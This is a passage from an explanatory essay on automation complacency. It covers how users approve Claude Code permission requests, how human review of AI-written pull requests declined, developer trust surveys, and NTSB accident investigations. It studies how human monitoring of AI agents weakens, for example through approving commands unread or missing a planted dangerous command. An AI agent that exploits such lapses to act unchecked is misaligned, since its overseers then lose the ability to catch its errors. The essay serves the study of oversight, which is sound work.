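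The increases in automatic approval and in interruptions could even come from different people. Some experienced users might approve everything automatically without looking, while others approve each step and interrupt often. Averages over all users would then show both figures rising, even if nobody had switched from approving each step to watching. The interruption rate within automatically approved sessions would be a better test of Anthropic's explanation.

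Some of the rise in automatic approval may have nothing to do with trust, since everyone started with manual approval and had to discover the automatic option. Some of it may also be justified, because a well-calibrated user would supervise a tool less as it improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

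### Approving without reading

Moving away from manual approval loses little if users weren't reading the requests anyway. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users approve requests without reading them, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reader would have approved them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object to some proposals, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

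Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test whether people read permission requests. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

This decline fits the positive loop, since the testers had approved dozens of requests without a bad result. However, most of the failure to check was there from the start, as it seems to have been in the flight simulation with constant automation. Tiredness could also explain the decline, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. All the testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest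 in the result, because it was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check.

Many users had arranged to see fewer permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without permission, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

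In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. New users may now never see most permission requests, so a session without manual approval is no longer evidence that the user chose to trust the agent.

### When reviewers run out of time

Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal ten months later, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

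| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code, so the decline in human review may not reflect growing complacency. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely as the others to receive a human review, and after the announcement they received about 9% more comments.

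Reviewers mainly lacked time. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved more of the rest without comment. Because there were more reviewers, the company's total number of commented reviews probably rose, even though the share of pull requests that received one fell by nearly half. Checking can therefore become much less thorough without any rise in trust.

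The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. This does not establish that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because a team reverses a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault. If 4 in 100 changes are faulty and the team discovers half of them, it reverses two, and it would still reverse two if the faults doubled to 8 in 100 and it discovered only a quarter.

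Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones written by AI. But they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but leave open whether harder-to-maintain code was building up unnoticed.

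Open-source projects show a smaller and less consistent change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, the same as in early 2024, before agents were in use. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

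Among "fleet operators", the heaviest users of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of this group's work in early 2024, so part of the difference predated the agents. GitHub also records only formal reviews, so its records don't show whether a programmer read an agent's code before submitting it.

### Trusting less and using more

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. The share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% that year to 62% in 2024, according to its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). In 2025, use and trust moved in opposite directions. The table combines results from its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) with 2024 figures that the news sites The Decoder and Tech Brew (2025) report.

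| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |

The 2026 survey used different questions about trust, so its results cannot show whether trust has risen or fallen since 2025. They do show how much trust depends on the task. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it with important decisions. About 66% used coding assistants or agents.

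Falling trust and rising use are hard to explain with models in which trust drives reliance. In Gao and Lee's model, use could still rise if people's confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the tools. A 2025 survey provides a little evidence for this, as 20% of respondents said that AI tools had made them less confident in their own problem-solving. Use may also have risen for reasons that do not involve trust.

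Employers are one source of pressure to use AI tools. He et al. note that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Pressure can also come from competitors. In Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), the engineer Marc Backes reports no pressure from his manager but expects to be left behind if he does not keep up.

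AI can also be worth using when it is often wrong, if its mistakes are quick to find. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to write a function by hand. An AI drafts it in one minute, and testing the draft takes five. If the draft fails, the developer writes the function by hand. If the AI is right half the time, the job takes 21 minutes on average, and the AI saves time as long as it is right more than 20% of the time. But if testing takes 25 minutes, the AI has to be right about 87% of the time just to break even. A developer's trust could therefore fall a lot without changing their decision to use AI for code that is quick to test.

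Heavier use may have reduced trust. People who ask AI for more code see more of its mistakes, and in 2025, 66% of respondents complained of solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". This would be an example of the negative feedback loop, and it should also lead developers to check the code more.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers in 2026, and 58% said they needed to spend more time reviewing AI output, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*. But a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells software for checking code, found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly and only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) presents this as a gap between distrust and verification. The gap is partly due to the wording of the survey, because a developer who checks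 everything except throwaway scripts would be counted as not fully trusting AI code and not always checking it, but may be behaving sensibly.

The yearly changes in the Stack Overflow results also need caution. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow recruits volunteers mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. More than 49,000 people responded in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026, and the survey does not follow the same people from year to year. Programmers who now ask an AI instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the invitation, which would make the remaining respondents look more sceptical.

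Trust and use still seem to go together among people surveyed at the same time. In a smaller survey that Stack Overflow (2026) published in March, 47% of weekly AI users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Trust may therefore help explain who uses AI most, while other pressures raise everyone's use.

### Users who leave

Dropout could distort usage logs, as it may have distorted the Volvo results, where some cautious drivers seem to have stopped using Pilot Assist.

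Anthropic compared users at different levels of experience, so its most experienced group includes only people who kept using the agent. The rate of automatic approval could therefore rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 always approve its actions automatically while 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users quit, 20 of the remaining 50 people approve automatically, and the rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. Anthropic found about the same increase and describes it as a steady accumulation of trust, though it probably has several causes.

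The users who leave may include those who reacted most strongly to a failure. Researchers could test this by following users from their first session and comparing the last sessions of those who left with ordinary sessions of those who stayed.

Records kept regardless of tool use avoid part of the problem. He and colleagues had the company's entire history of pull requests, so developers stayed in the data whether or not they used AI. Of the 564 developers active for at least three months, 113 never used either of the company's two main AI tools. Surveys can reach non-users too, but they need to ask about past use to distinguish people who never tried AI tools from people who gave them up. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, the 16% of respondents who did not use AI tools and had no plans to could include both.

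### People who never used the system

News of a failure can also change the attitudes of people who have no experience of the system. The American Automobile Association (AAA) had already been asking Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | 75% |
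| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |

Fear of self-driving cars rose by ten percentage points between surveys taken before and after the crash, according to *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018). It rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%, according to MIT Technology Review. Ten months after the crash, overall fear had fallen only from 73% to 71%, and AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) concludes that attitudes had not recovered. Digital Trends reports that the 2019 survey reached 1,008 adults by telephone, so its margin of error was about three points and the fall could be chance.

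There was other bad news besides the crash in Tempe. Carrier Management (2018), an insurance publication, also lists the death of a Tesla driver in California the same month and six crashes that General Motors had reported the previous autumn. The size of the effect also depends on which earlier survey is used for comparison. Fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017, and the 73% in April 2018 was still below the levels of 2016 and early 2017. The crashes may have caused new fear or ended a brief spell of optimism. AAA also questioned different people each time, so its results cannot show whether the people who became afraid in 2018 were still afraid in 2019.

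If the fear did last, a likely reason is that people lacked experience with self-driving cars. In the Ulm simulator, drivers regained their trust after the car completed one more manoeuvre. Few Americans in 2018 had any opportunity to ride in a self-driving car, and safe trips rarely make the news, so their distrust could persist even if nobody chose to stop using the cars.

This fear did not extend to all automation in cars. More than half of the drivers in the April 2018 survey wanted semi-autonomous features in their next vehicle. In another AAA survey that year, most people thought driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control could do much more than they can.

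## Accident investigations

Accident investigators have minute-by-minute accounts of what a few people did on a single day. Surveys and usage logs cover many more people but seldom show what any one of them was looking at when the automation failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has blamed overreliance on automation for accidents at sea and on the road. It has detailed evidence of what people failed to check, but much less of how they got into the habit of not checking.

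### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable came loose about an hour after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. It chirped for one second and displayed two small abbreviations, which none of the officers noticed. Over the next day and a half, the wind and sea pushed the ship 17 miles off course, and it ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

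The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, and the captain repeatedly phoned or visited the bridge to ask about progress. But the plotted positions came from the same GPS receiver that was guiding the autopilot, so they were bound to agree with it. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the ship's true position when it grounded. Two officers testified that they had compared the two systems during the voyage, and one recalled a difference of only about a mile a few hours before the grounding, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing them.

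The officers also interpreted other evidence to match the electronic map. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about when and where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and did not confirm it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had because the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water ahead, the second officer took no action.

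The GPS had worked well for about three years, and the NTSB suggests that this record may have convinced the officers that they no longer needed a second source. That would be the positive loop, but it does not explain the second officer's behavior well. He ignored the most warnings, yet he had joined the ship only on 1 May and had stood watch alone for less than three weeks. He learned the job by working alongside the other officers, so he may have copied their habits without the experience that produced them.

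The officers had also seen the GPS fail. Sometimes the signal became unreliable for a few minutes and the map on the radar screen jumped about, which usually set off a loud alarm. The officers had learned by trial and error to switch the autopilot to another mode until the signal returned. They had noticed failures and changed their behaviour, as the negative loop requires, but they had not begun routinely comparing the GPS with other sources. They had apparently learned that a bad GPS signal would be obvious.

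This time the alarm could not sound. It was triggered when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, from the same speed and compass readings, so the two positions agreed. Noticing failures can therefore increase people's reliance on automation if they learn to wait for a warning.

### The Tempe test vehicle

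The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had an employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was looking down 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react to the pedestrian.

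The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, so she could have become careless over time. But the NTSB analysed her glances only on the final trip, so it is unknown whether she had watched the road more closely on earlier ones. Her inattention did not obviously build up during that trip. She had put the phone in the centre console before setting off, and her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came on the first lap, more than 20 minutes before the crash.

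Her working conditions had also changed. When she started training, Uber put two people in each test car, but in late October 2017 she switched to working alone. Without a colleague beside her, she could have started using her phone even if her trust in the car had stayed the same.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the driver that its automation was disengaging. She took over within three seconds, recorded the event on a tablet and switched the automation back on ten seconds later. If this made her more watchful, the effect did not last, because she looked down 23 times in the final three minutes before the crash. As on the Royal Majesty, the earlier problem had triggered a warning. But the car never classified the pedestrian as a pedestrian, and it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

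The negative loop is easier to see in Uber's response to the crash. The company stopped road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. But the death, the federal investigation and Arizona's suspension of Uber's tests would probably have forced the company to supervise the cars more closely, whatever its managers thought of the automation.

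### Two crashes in hands-free cars

Ford's BlueCruise steers a car and controls its speed on approved highways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road, and a camera tracks where they look. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024. In San Antonio, a driver using BlueCruise hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane, killing its driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another driver using BlueCruise ran into two stationary cars and killed two people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked.

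The San Antonio driver received warnings to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked ahead for at most about one second and spent much of the rest looking at the console screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station. Yet the monitoring system classified him as attentive, because even a brief glance at the road reset its timer. Like the Tesla drivers who learned to nudge the steering wheel, a driver could satisfy the system without paying much attention.

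The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, but that does not show how often he had used BlueCruise or seen it make a mistake. He told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention, and later declined an interview through his lawyer.

Investigators learned even less about the Philadelphia driver's history and could not establish how much she had driven the car before. She had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB again named overreliance among the causes, but alcohol could explain much of her behaviour. Without a record of her earlier driving, the crash is not evidence that successful trips had made her monitor the automation less.

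### False alarms and silent warnings

The Royal Majesty also had an alarm for shallow water. At sea, the officers normally set it to sound when less than three metres of water remained under the ship. In port they set it to zero, because it would otherwise have sounded continuously. On this voyage, nobody changed it back. The ship crossed several shallow areas before it grounded, and the NTSB estimates that the correct setting might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes earlier.

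The crew had disabled a useful warning because of unwanted alarms. They had a good reason to silence it in port and apparently forgot to turn it back on, and there is no sign that they distrusted it. Self-reinforcing distrust would also have led them to switch it off, so an investigator could not infer distrust from the setting alone.

In the road accidents, engineers had limited the cars' responses to avoid false alarms. Uber's software waited one second after detecting an emergency that required hard braking, in case the danger was not real. If a collision had become unavoidable by then, the software slowed the car only gradually. In Tempe, it recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up most of the remaining time.

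Ford had programmed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it might mistake signs or bridges for stopped cars and brake for no reason. Both Fords were travelling faster than that. They had a separate emergency braking system, but Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect the system to respond reliably to a stationary car under such conditions.

These choices spare drivers false alarms but hide the automation's weaknesses. A car that often braked for bridges would annoy its driver, but the driver would learn that the car was bad at recognising stationary objects. A car that ignores both bridges and stopped vehicles seems to work perfectly until there is a stopped vehicle ahead. Ford's owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit on the cruise control, so drivers had little chance to learn about it safely. Engineers who respond sensibly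 to unreliable sensors may therefore strengthen the positive loop in drivers.

### Complacency as an investigator's finding

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study human error, argued in 2004 that "complacency" is a folk label that people apply after an accident. The label seems to explain why someone failed to check, but may only rename that failure. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support concepts such as trust in automation, and that researchers can measure these concepts separately from how well people perform.

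The reply is stronger for experiments than for accident investigations. In the life-support simulator, researchers recorded people's checks before the aid failed and controlled what each group had experienced. Accident investigators usually have one person to study, and they start examining that person's behaviour because an accident followed it.

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio driver's distraction to overreliance on automation, which it defines partly as using automation without properly monitoring it. But the main evidence that he relied too much on the car is that he was distracted. The earlier warnings make the finding more plausible, though drivers without automation also look at navigation screens for too long. Data on how often he looked away when driving the same car by hand would have been a better test.

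Accident investigators also use laboratory findings to explain accidents. In the Tempe report, the NTSB describes the operator's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", citing the flight-simulation experiment of Parasuraman and colleagues and the grounding of the Royal Majesty. But the NTSB had already used that experiment in 1997 to help explain the grounding, so the two accidents do not independently confirm the experiment's findings.

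As in the experiments, setting a standard in advance avoids part of the problem. Uber required its operators to watch the road and banned them from using phones, so the Tempe operator was complacent by the company's own rules. The standard on the Royal Majesty was less clear, because the cruise line told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not say how or require them to compare GPS with Loran-C. Even a clear rule would not show whether someone checked too little because of earlier successes.

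Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Less than two hours before the Royal Majesty grounded, a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position far from where the Royal Majesty's second officer believed he was. Although the call looks like an obvious warning to someone who knows the outcome, it conveyed no urgency and was mixed with conversation in Portuguese, and the NTSB judged it reasonable that he had not responded.

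### The accidents that did not happen

Shortly before the San Antonio crash, another driver came upon the same stopped car and changed lanes in time. She appears in the NTSB report only because she witnessed the collision behind her. The NTSB would not have investigated if the Ford driver had also looked up and swerved, even if he had learned to watch the road because of an earlier fault in BlueCruise.

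The rules for reporting crashes also leave out drivers who noticed a problem and braked in time. US carmakers must report a crash if partial automation was on within 30 seconds of it and the consequences were serious enough, such as a death, a hospital visit or an inflated airbag. Ford filed 35 such reports between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB thinks the national data on these crashes are probably incomplete.

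Accident reports therefore cannot show how common careless monitoring is. Suppose that 1,000 drivers in each of two fleets come upon a stopped car that their automation fails to detect:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive drivers | 100 | 300 |
| Crashes among them | 30 | 30 |
| Attentive drivers | 900 | 700 |
| Crashes among them | 9 | 9 |

In each fleet, investigators would examine 39 crashes and find an inattentive driver in 30 of them. Inattention would be three times as common in fleet B, perhaps because its drivers had seen fewer failures and become less watchful, but investigators could not tell this from the crashes.

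Uber's records include a rare case in which an operator's attention apparently prevented a worse collision. The operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, and hit a parked car instead. Without the parked car, there would have been no collision to record. Careless monitoring also went mostly unrecorded. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018, but the real number was probably higher, because supervisors usually reviewed the in-car videos only after someone reported a problem.

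Uber could have used its in-car videos of operators to study questions that the crash investigation could not answer. It could have compared operators' first trips with their fiftieth, and measured whether they watched the road more closely after the automation disengaged. But according to the NTSB, supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.
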